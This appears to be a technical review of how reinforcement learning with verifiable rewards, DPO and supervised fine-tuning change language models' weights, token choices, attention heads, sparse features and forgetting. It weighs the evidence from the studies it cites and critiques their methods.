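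In GRPO runs on five models, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in a GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter model, only 0.54 per cent of weights in the 32-bit copy stayed the same after an update. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the same training done entirely in 32-bit numbers produced equally good models with almost no unchanged weights. It is more accurate to say that most weights change too little to alter their bfloat16 values than to describe them as untouched by training, as Mukherjee and colleagues had.

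A fixed tolerance adds another error, because a weight of 0.001 can move to the next bfloat16 value, about 0.000008 away, and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight, so that a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. On this measure, RLVR left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent. The lowest RLVR figures came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for more than 3,000 steps.

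The gap between RLVR and SFT thus remains under a more accurate count of changed weights, but it isn't due only to their different objectives. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate for RLVR, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Reinforcement learning usually needs a lower learning rate than SFT to stay stable, so some of the gap probably comes from the learning rate.

### Are the changed weights special?

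If the same weights change in every run, they may form a subnetwork that matters for what the model learns. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds. About 60 per cent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. The overlap was also well above chance when they varied the seed, data and algorithm together.

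They then repeated the training but froze every weight outside the subnetwork. The resulting models did as well as the originals or better. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, accuracy on a mathematics test was 72.2 per cent, compared with 69.8 per cent for the original. For DPO, 94.0 per cent of the final weights matched those from full training, and for PRIME 90.5 per cent did, but these figures include the frozen weights, which were bound to match. Training had left 77 per cent of the weights unchanged in the public PRIME model. If the repeated run used a subnetwork of the same size, only about 59 per cent of the weights that were free to differ ended up the same.

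Rounding may also explain some of the overlap. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR runs from one starting model and found that changes in stored values fell on small weights more often than chance would predict. A small update is enough to change the stored value of a small weight, so small weights will tend to appear changed in every run.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model's structure also influences which weights change. They rotated or reordered parts of some attention layers in a way that preserved the model's behaviour, and the overlap between runs fell to chance level in those layers. But a rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so rounding could also contribute to this result.

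The measurements of whole matrices are better evidence, because they don't depend on which individual weights cross a rounding threshold. Each weight matrix amplifies some directions of its input much more than others. RLVR barely rotated these dominant directions, while SFT rotated them substantially. This difference held even between two models with similar mathematics scores. DPO and agent-training checkpoints resembled the RLVR ones.

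RLVR doesn't seem to depend on changing the particular weights that full training changes, at least in small models. Adewuyi and colleagues ran RLVR on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, training a random 1 per cent of the weights and freezing the rest. They tried 20 random selections. Nearly all matched or beat full training, although any two shared only about 1 per cent of their weights. Accuracy fell sharply once fewer than about 0.01 per cent of the weights could change.

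These runs used a learning rate 100 times higher than full training, which may explain the result. Changing one hundredth as many weights, but moving each 100 times as far, should change the loss by roughly the same amount. The runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps and collapsed more often than full training, so random selections may be less reliable in longer runs.

Studies also appear to disagree about how complicated the weight change is, but their findings are compatible. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update matrices had over 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank, meaning that they change the output in almost every available direction. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, trained a rank-32 adapter to imitate each of four reinforcement learning models, using only 100 problems. The adapters had less than half a per cent as many parameters as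 the base models and matched the trained models' accuracy on two mathematics tests. Rank counts every direction equally, however small the change in that direction, and rounding alone can spread small changes over many directions. The adapter experiment shows that a simple change is enough for the accuracy gain, although the original training may have made a more complicated one.

### Few token choices change

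In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared next-token probabilities in Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR. The team ran both models on the trained model's answers to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. At each token, it computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap.

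Divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL, a model trained with GRPO, and at more than 83 per cent for DAPO, a GRPO variant with no KL penalty and looser limits on each update. SFT changed many more positions. On average, the differences were largest near the start of an answer, which sets the approach, and rose slightly again near the end. Where SimpleRL and the base model clearly diverged, SimpleRL's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 90 per cent of the time. For DAPO, this was true more than 80 per cent of the time.

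Akgül and colleagues measured how often training changes the most likely token. Across four pairs of base and trained models, tested on the base model's answers, it changed at 1 to 4 per cent of positions. The new most likely token was almost always among the base model's top five. The base model was also unusually uncertain at these positions, with an entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability) 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

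To see whether these few positions explain the higher scores, the Qwen team let one model write each answer but took the next token from the other model wherever their probabilities clearly differed. The table gives the average number of tokens that changed in each answer and the accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Main writer | Replacement tokens from | Tokens replaced | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
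|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

The recovery in accuracy is partly built into the method. If the trained model's token replaces the base model's wherever the two models clearly differ, the resulting text is nearly the same as the trained model's. Akgül and colleagues report that their version of the swap reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This was guaranteed because they used no random sampling and replaced every token on which the models disagreed, which produced the trained model's own answer.

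In the Qwen experiments, the first few token replacements improved accuracy, and it kept rising with more replacements. The choice of token also matters, since random alternatives did no better than the base model in the experiment by Akgül and colleagues. They also tried using the trained model's token wherever the base model was uncertain, whether or not the two models disagreed. This matched the trained model in one pair of models and clearly improved on the base model in the others.

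Akgül and colleagues then trained models only at uncertain positions, using a few hundred of the base model's own answers. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, matched or beat full reinforcement learning on mathematics tests. This is good evidence that a small correction can produce much of the gain, but it doesn't settle whether a new sequence of familiar choices amounts to a new ability.

### Why can a small weight change have a large effect?

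Small weight changes can have a large effect partly because many of them can add up in the same direction. Suppose a component computes a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, each equal to +1 or −1, and its weights have a typical size of 0.02. If the signs of the inputs and weights are unrelated, most contributions cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28. Now suppose training moves every weight by 0.0001, half a per cent of its typical size, in whichever direction raises the sum. These changes don't cancel, so the sum rises by 4,096 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.41, about a third of its typical size. Gradient descent produces this kind of coordination. In the toxicity experiments by Lee and colleagues, tens of thousands of tiny contributions together shifted the residual stream.

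A small shift in the logits is most likely to change the preferred token when two tokens are almost tied. If the leading token has a probability of 0.48 and its rival 0.42, raising the rival's logit by 0.2 makes the rival more likely. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, the same shift has almost no effect. This explains why the preferred token changes mostly where the base model is uncertain.

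Each token becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so a different choice early in a proof can lead to a different method, even if the models before and after training would continue the same text identically from that point. Small improvements also compound. If an answer depends on 20 independent decisions and the model gets each right 90 per cent of the time, it gets all of them right 12 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per decision, that rises to 54 per cent. This exaggerates the effect, because real models can sometimes recover from a bad choice, but it shows how changing a few tokens can greatly change accuracy.

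### Do activations spread out or contract?

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's activations make use of. They took the final-layer activation at the last token of many texts and computed the share pᵢ of the total variance that lies along each principal direction. The effective rank is

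exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 4 if the variance is spread evenly over four directions, and about 2.6 if one direction has 70 per cent of the variance and the other three have 10 per cent each.

In Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, the effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO and fell throughout RLVR. The RLVR model beat the DPO model on a mathematics test when each had 16 attempts per problem, but lost to it with 256 attempts. Li and colleagues suggest that RLVR concentrates the activations on directions that help earn reward, and that this makes the answers less varied. The evidence is a correlation from a single training pipeline, so the fall in effective rank may not be the cause of the reduced variety.

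Effective rank is also a poor measure of how far a stage moved the activations, because rotating all of them together would leave it unchanged. A direction with little variance can still be important. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in OLMo 2 7B, the model's accuracy on science questions fell from 97.0 to 15.5 per cent, but removing those ten directions barely affected its accuracy.

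### Is DPO a smaller step than SFT?

A study of model answers makes it easier to compare the size of each stage's effect, though it is only indirect evidence about activations. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options while answering as a particular kind of person. They changed one attribute of the person at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how much the log-odds of the first option changed. The study covers 57 attributes and many questions, so each checkpoint has a long list of these effects.

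If x is the list before a training stage and y is the list after it, the total change is ‖y − x‖/‖x‖. For OLMo 3, it was 0.892 for SFT and 0.868 for DPO, so the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts. To find out whether a stage mostly made all the effects stronger or weaker together, Zhou and colleagues looked for the single multiplier g that best predicts y from x. They then computed

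R = ‖y − gx‖² / ‖y − x‖²

R is the squared error that remains after scaling the original effects by the best single multiplier, as a share of the squared error from assuming no change. For example, if two effects of 1 and 2 become 1.8 and 3.6, the total change is 0.8 and R is 0, because multiplying both effects by 1.8 gives the new values exactly. If they become 2.6 and 1.2, the total change is still 0.8, but R is 1, because no multiplier reduces the error.

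| Stage | OLMo 3: total change | OLMo 3: R | Tülu 3: total change | Tülu 3: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.892 | 0.966 | 1.255 | 0.636 |
| DPO | 0.868 | 0.274 | 0.684 | 0.219 |

In OLMo 3, SFT mostly changed the effects relative to one another, while DPO mostly amplified them, by a factor of about 1.8. A general increase in the model's confidence in its answers, much like the effect of lowering the sampling temperature, would explain the amplification but not the whole change, because scaling leaves about a quarter of the squared error unexplained. In Tülu 3, DPO changed the effects less than SFT did, and again mostly scaled them.

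RLVR, the final stage in these pipelines, hardly changed the persona effects. Predicting no change gave a squared error of 1 per cent of the effects' squared size in OLMo 3 and 1.8 per cent in Tülu 3. Questions about people's opinions and decisions have little in common with typical RLVR prompts, though, so RLVR may have had much larger effects on mathematics or code.

### Connections between components

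Zhang and colleagues studied four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. They used edge attribution patching, which gives each connection between components a score estimating how much it matters for the loss. They call the average absolute score over all connections "activation intensity". They also used the entropy of the score distribution to measure how varied the scores are, and its kurtosis to check whether a few connections have extreme scores.

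The results depend on how much of each answer's opening the analysis includes. These are the changes in activation intensity for three of the pairs:

| Test and share of an average answer | DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | Mistral, PPO | Qwen2.5, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 10% | +5% | +12% | 0% |
| GSM8K, 30% | +9% | +15% | 0% |
| GSM8K, 50% | +13% | +20% | −1% |
| College Math, 10% | −2% | +10% | 0% |
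| College Math, 30% | −1% | +8% | −1% |
| College Math, 50% | +2% | +16% | −5% |

The fourth pair, a distilled Qwen model trained further with GRPO, showed increases of 6 to 24 per cent. Intensity therefore usually rose after PPO and GRPO, but for DeepSeek-Math on College Math it fell in three of four settings and rose by only 2 per cent in the one with the longest excerpts.

The connection scores also tended to become more varied after PPO and GRPO. In DeepSeek-Math, their entropy rose from 0.137 to 0.323 on GSM8K and from 0.253 to 0.283 on College Math, measured on excerpts half the length of an average answer. After DPO, entropy rose on GSM8K but fell on College Math in all but the shortest excerpts. DPO consistently reduced kurtosis, so extreme scores became less dominant.

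Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to sampling. PPO and GRPO train on newly generated responses, which may bring more of the network into use, while DPO learns from stored pairs of responses. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence that the algorithms differ. The study's only DPO-trained model belongs to the Qwen2.5 family, unlike the DeepSeek-Math and Mistral models, and no PPO or GRPO model started from the same checkpoint. The model family or its earlier training could therefore be responsible for the contrast. A fair test would apply all three algorithms to the same starting model.

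Intensity can also rise without more information flowing through a connection. The score multiplies a component's output by the gradient of the loss, so it can rise when the loss becomes more sensitive to that output, even if the output stays the same. More varied connection scores are compatible with the lower effective rank that Li and colleagues found after RLVR, because a model can use a wider range of connections to produce activations that lie along fewer directions.

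### Attention heads that appear during training

Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used a more accurate form of edge attribution to find the heads involved in solving mathematics problems. They called a head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same mathematics dataset with SFT and with GRPO, and mapped the circuit every 100 steps. SFT added many attention heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most remained until the end. GRPO added far fewer. During GRPO training, heads entered and left the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the accuracy reward. The researchers interpret this as a search in which GRPO tests heads and keeps those that help.

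The cut-off used to define the circuit may be a simpler explanation. The circuit contains only the connections with the highest scores, so a head can "emerge" when its score rises from just below the cut-off to just above it. If GRPO changes most heads only a little, those near the cut-off would enter and leave the circuit even if training involved no search. Heads that emerged during SFT would look more stable if their scores had risen further above the cut-off. Reporting the scores would help to distinguish a new function from a small increase in an old one.

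Park and colleagues tested the heads' importance by switching off groups of roughly five to ten. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, switching off the emergent heads lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent and the AIME 2025 score from 26.6 to 16.6. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the AIME 2024 score rose from 40.0 to 53.3. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem and the rise to 53.3 is four. Switching off about ten of the heads that emerged during SFT had a much clearer effect, often bringing scores close to zero.

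The GRPO heads are harder to interpret. Park and colleagues took the heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K and scaled their activations in the starting model. Multiplying the activations by 1.3 raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 56 to 60, but halving them raised it more, to 63, and cut the AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 3.3. The heads clearly affect how the model solves problems, but strengthening them doesn't consistently make it better at mathematics.

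## Why does reinforcement learning keep more of the base model's features than supervised fine-tuning?

SFT usually changes more of a network than reinforcement learning does, whether measured by altered weights, changed token choices or new attention heads. Shi and colleagues asked whether SFT also changes more features, and whether this explains why it so often damages abilities outside the training task. They found clear evidence that SFT changes more features, but much weaker evidence that a few features cause reinforcement learning's gains beyond the training task. Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning preserves more mainly because the model trains on its own current answers.

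### The same problems, two kinds of training

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, with a reward for a correct final answer and no KL penalty. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote worked answers, and the team kept only those that reached the correct result. These are the accuracies in per cent:

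| Test | Qwen3-4B: base | SFT | RL | Qwen2.5-7B: base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

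Outside mathematics, reinforcement learning raised nine of the ten scores, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered nine. The largest gap is on CommonsenseQA, where Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 77.6 to 30.1 after SFT but only to 76.1 after reinforcement learning.

Some of these differences probably come from answer format. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing scores 20 per cent, and Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1. The same model scored 78.5 per cent on SciQ, so it can answer simple questions. It may be able to work out many of the CommonsenseQA answers but fail to give them in the required form. Reinforcement learning could then have raised the score to 50.5 largely by fixing the format. Likewise, a model that has learned to write long worked solutions may do badly on a test that requires an immediate answer. This seems to be why Qwen2.5-7B's CommonsenseQA score collapsed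 after SFT, since its scores on the other four tests fell by only 2 to 8 points.

### Which features does each method add or drop?

The team trained crosscoders on the middle layer of each model and compared decoder norms. Most features had similar norms before and after training with either method. SFT also produced many features with a normalised relative norm above 0.8, including some close to 1, which suggests that the base model lacks them. Other features had values close to 0, so SFT seems to have dropped them. After reinforcement learning, few features were at either extreme. A joint crosscoder for all three models showed the same difference, as did a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

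The contrast between RL and SFT is more believable than the feature counts, which the standard sparsity penalty may have inflated. Also, half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, which probably resemble the worked answers used for SFT. That would make SFT's changes easier to find.

Shi and colleagues tracked the features over time by saving five checkpoints per run, training a crosscoder on each, and listing the 50 features most specific to the trained model. Across checkpoints, the SFT lists overlapped heavily from early in training, but the reinforcement learning lists had almost nothing in common until near the end. The researchers conclude that SFT quickly settles on a fixed set of features while reinforcement learning keeps reordering them.

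The cut-off may explain this, as it may explain why attention heads came and went during GRPO. Few features stand out after reinforcement learning, so many may have nearly the same score. If the 50th feature scored 0.62 and the 200th scored 0.60, random variation of 0.02 between crosscoders could change much of the list. The paper also doesn't explain how features were matched between separately trained crosscoders, which may number the same feature differently.

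### Similar activations, different sparse features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* found that SFT changed a model's SAE feature values much more than its activations. It used a frozen SAE to compare Gemma 3 1B before and after separate SFT runs on logical inference, school mathematics, refusal of harmful requests and tool calling. The cosine similarity between activations before and after training never fell below 0.96. For feature values, the similarity after training on logical inference was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22 of 26.

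The two results are compatible. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28 per cent of their length. Activations also tend to share a large common component, which keeps their cosine high even when the smaller components that distinguish one text from another have changed. An SAE sets any feature below a threshold to zero, so a small shift can switch features on or off. A random shift of the same size might have the same effect, but the paper doesn't test this. Without that comparison, or a reinforcement learning run, the drop to 0.557 doesn't show that SFT is unusually disruptive.

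The paper also perturbed activations along the main directions of change and looked up the features that switched on or off most often. Many had no obvious link to the task. After training on school mathematics, five of the ten features examined at layer 7 were about unrelated topics. After training on logical inference, four of the ten at layer 22 were about computer code. This evidence is only suggestive because so few features were examined.

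The paper's claim that safety training mainly affects early layers is doubtful. It rests on finding 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method picked ten features for each direction it flagged as unusual, so the counts differ because it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By the paper's own similarity measure, safety training changed the later layer more, with a cosine of 0.707 at layer 22 and 0.898 at layer 7.

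### Do a few features explain the wider gains?

Shi and colleagues looked for features behind the reinforcement learning model's improvement on tests outside mathematics. For each test, they selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. They encoded both models' activations at the last token and computed each feature's average increase from the base model to the reinforcement learning model. They kept features whose increase exceeded 20 per cent of the largest increase on that test. Fifty features met this threshold on all five tests in Qwen3-4B, and 16 did in Qwen2.5-7B.

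The team then set these features to zero in the trained models and, separately, to a fixed high value of 3.0 in the base models. They scored both interventions on the selected questions and repeated them on two tests not used to choose the features, LogiQA and PIQA. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with the gain that random guessing would bring on questions the base model always gets wrong:

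| Test (answer options) | Zeroed in 4B RL model | Zeroed in 7B RL model | Amplified in 4B base | Amplified in 7B base | Gain from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (4) | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 | +25 |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 | +20 |
| HeadQA (4 or 5) | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 | +20 to 25 |
| SciQ (4) | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 | +25 |
| ARC-Challenge (4) | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 | +25 |
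| LogiQA (4) | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 | +25 |
| PIQA (2) | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 | +50 |

The choice of questions nearly guarantees these signs. The trained model starts with every selected question right and the base model with every one wrong, so the trained model's score can only fall and the base model's can only rise. This is clearest on PIQA, where each question has two options, so any changed answer switches between right and wrong. A gain of 28.2 points there means only that amplification changed 28.2 per cent of the answers.

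On the two new tests, amplification did no better than guessing. Some of the other gains are larger, especially the 55.6 points on SciQ, and are harder to explain as random disturbance. The team does not report two checks needed to show that these particular features matter: changing the same number of random features by the same amount, and scoring all questions, including those the base model already gets right.

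The label "generalisation" is also questionable. On CommonsenseQA, reinforcement learning slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, so more answers must have changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The search for features that explained the changes covered only the answers that improved.

The overlap between tests, which exceeded 80 per cent in places, may come from how the researchers measured changes in features. Instead of using the crosscoder's single value per feature, they encoded each model's activations separately and subtracted the results. If the encoder has larger weights for the trained model, a feature can seem to increase even when the two models' activations are identical. The same features would then tend to stand out on every test.

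Shi and colleagues infer from the amplification results that the base model already has the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it. This may be true, but features that make a model give its answer in the expected format would have the same effect.

### Staying close to the starting model

*RL's Razor* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on particular features. Many response distributions solve a task equally well, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and spreads the remaining 0.6 over wrong answers. The closest distribution that is always correct keeps the 3:1 ratio, so the two answers get probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92. An SFT teacher that always writes the second answer is just as correct, but imitating it perfectly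 gives a divergence of log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30.

For a right-or-wrong reward, the exponential tilt formula also converges to this closest solution as β approaches zero. The paper proves that policy gradient training reaches the closest correct solution the model can represent, even with no KL penalty, under idealised conditions that real neural networks don't fully meet.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a small network to recognise clothing and to label images of digits as even or odd. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct label. They then trained the network further on digits alone. The KL divergence from the starting model on the digit task predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing with an R² of 0.96, for both SFT and reinforcement learning. Changes in activations predicted it less well, with an R² of 0.52 to 0.55. SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence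 caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In language models, the divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71.

The paper also took SFT and reinforcement learning models with similar accuracy on the new task and compared each one's internal geometry with that of its starting model. The measure is close to 1 when passages that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and the SFT model scored 0.56. Format mismatches on a benchmark can't explain this gap, so it supports Shi and colleagues' finding that SFT changes more inside the model than reinforcement learning does.

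### Does it matter who wrote the answers?

Unlike reinforcement learning, SFT usually imitates another model, trains on a fixed set of answers, and never lowers the probability of a wrong answer. *RL's Razor* tested some of these differences separately on science questions. A version of reinforcement learning that trained only on the model's own correct samples behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which trained on fixed responses from outside the model and lowered the probability of wrong ones, behaved much like SFT. Learning from wrong answers therefore doesn't seem to be what limits forgetting.

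Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested whether the other model is to blame. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time: following exact instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). "Self-SFT" used correct answers that the starting model had written itself, while ordinary SFT used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, for the two smallest models:

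| Model and training task | SFT | Self-SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Self-SFT caused far more forgetting than GRPO in most cases, and more than ordinary SFT in three of the six. Training on the model's own answers is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. In a further test, the model generated new answers at the start of each epoch, and SFT on these answers matched or beat ordinary SFT on the training task with little or no forgetting. The answers apparently have to come from the model as it changes during training.

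A likely reason is that SFT trains on fixed answers, which become outdated as training proceeds. It keeps raising the probability of the same few texts, even when the model already solves the problem in other ways. With GRPO, the model stops learning from a problem once every sampled answer is right.

Chen and colleagues also removed GRPO's KL penalty, which made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's advantage estimate, learned the tasks less well but also generally forgot little. *TMS* (2026) reports that SFT on answers from a nearly current version of the model, without any reward, causes about as little drift and forgetting as GRPO, so the reward itself is not essential for preserving old abilities.

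### Limits of the KL explanation

KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. Its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52 across the small models that Chen and colleagues tested. Llama 1B diverged less after self-SFT on MMLU than after ordinary SFT, but forgot more.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a stronger exception. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued training that model with reinforcement learning. The final model's outputs diverged more from the original model's than those of the SFT-only model did, but it retained more of the original's abilities. Its circuit for the science task included about 68 per cent of the attention heads in the original circuit, compared with 52 per cent after SFT alone.

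These percentages should be compared with chance, because each circuit contains about half of all the heads. On average, a random set the size of the SFT circuit would include 46 per cent of the original heads, and one the size of the reinforcement learning circuit would include 51 per cent. The SFT circuit overlaps with the original only slightly more than a random set would. Repeating the circuit search on the unchanged model would show how much of the apparent loss is noise. Reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so the experiment can't show what it would have preserved on its own.

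*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) points to interference between similar representations as the way old knowledge gets damaged, which a divergence in outputs doesn't explain. When SFT taught new facts attached to meaningful names, the model drifted by about 11 per cent on the paper's measure. When random identifiers replaced the names, drift levelled off near 5 per cent. Drift also stayed near 5 per cent with meaningful names when self-distillation, which uses the model's own predictions as a training target, kept the outputs stable. Penalising changes to the weights didn't give the same benefit.

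### What outcome rewards leave open

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked answers trains a model on their style as well as their results. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove that imitating a teacher's style can cause errors on an old task even when every example is correct. In their simplified classifier, each answer has several equivalent wordings, such as "4" and "four". SFT trains the classifier to match the teacher's preferred wording, while reinforcement learning rewards all correct wordings equally.

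The damage occurs because the classifier picks the single highest-scoring wording. Suppose that on an old problem, both wordings of the correct answer score 1.0 and both wordings of a wrong answer score 0.8. If SFT adds 0.5 to the teacher's favourite wording of the wrong answer and subtracts 0.5 from the other, the wrong answer's average score is still 0.8, but the classifier now picks it because the favourite wording scores 1.3. The proof assumes a linear model that starts with no preference between wordings and trains on exact average gradients. It shows that style alone can cause forgetting, but not how much forgetting style causes in a real language model.

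How well the teacher matches the student may also matter. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on almost the same mathematics data as Shi and colleagues, again with Qwen3-32B as the SFT teacher. SFT lowered Gemma's scores on all the tests outside its training domain. The Qwen student improved on some knowledge and planning tests and beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between the students to the closer match between two Qwen models, although the students also differ in other ways.

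Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting on some tasks, and the two models often changed in opposite directions on the same test. The researchers' explanation is that training favours strategies that work on many training problems, so performance on a new task improves if the task needs those strategies and declines if it needs others. Preserving most of the base model's features therefore doesn't guarantee that the model keeps all its abilities.

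### The learning rate

Shi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for SFT, fifty times the 0.000001 they used for reinforcement learning. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tested the effect of learning rate in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They trained four models with about 1 billion parameters each using SFT at several learning rates, then compared checkpoints with the same training loss. Higher rates caused more forgetting and rotated the main directions of the activations further from the base model. SAE features in Gemma 3 followed the same pattern.

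The features move in proportion to the size of a training step, but the loss improves less than proportionally. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.1 and rotates the activations by 1 degree, while a step four times as large lowers it by 0.2 and rotates them by 4 degrees. Two small steps would then lower the loss as much as the large one, with half the rotation.

The learning rate can't explain the whole difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for both and still found that SFT caused more forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting in self-SFT, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs. Shi and colleagues did not vary the rate, so some of the features they attribute to SFT may come from its larger steps. Training crosscoders on SFT models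 trained at lower rates, and on models trained on newly generated answers each epoch, would help separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the training data.

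## Does training on verifiable rewards create new features or strengthen existing ones?

Shi and colleagues used crosscoders to compare models and found that reinforcement learning seemed to add few features that the base model lacked. This fits the view that training on verifiable rewards mostly draws out abilities a model already has. Researchers have tested that view mainly by counting the problems a model can solve before and after training. Studies of features offer more direct evidence, but nearly all of it comes from small models, and how to interpret it depends on what counts as a new feature.

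### Does RLVR extend what a model can solve?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current methods of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) do not give models new reasoning abilities. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's success. It solved 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems at least once, and the researchers found a sound derivation for 24 of them.

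Yue and colleagues also measured how well the base model predicts the trained model's answers. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) was about as low on these answers as on the most predictable of its own. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems and because a few decisive tokens can have little effect on an average. If five tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a probability of 0.01 instead of 1, perplexity rises by only 2.3 per cent, but the whole answer becomes ten billion times less likely.

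*ProRL* (2025), a paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, presents the best-known opposing view, that RLVR can find solutions absent from the base model, given enough training time and unfamiliar tasks. Its most striking evidence is a group of tasks that the base model never solved, however many times the researchers sampled it, but the trained model solved every time. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), sets out both positions and describes a conditional consensus that RLVR sharpens the choice among solutions where the base model already succeeds, but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

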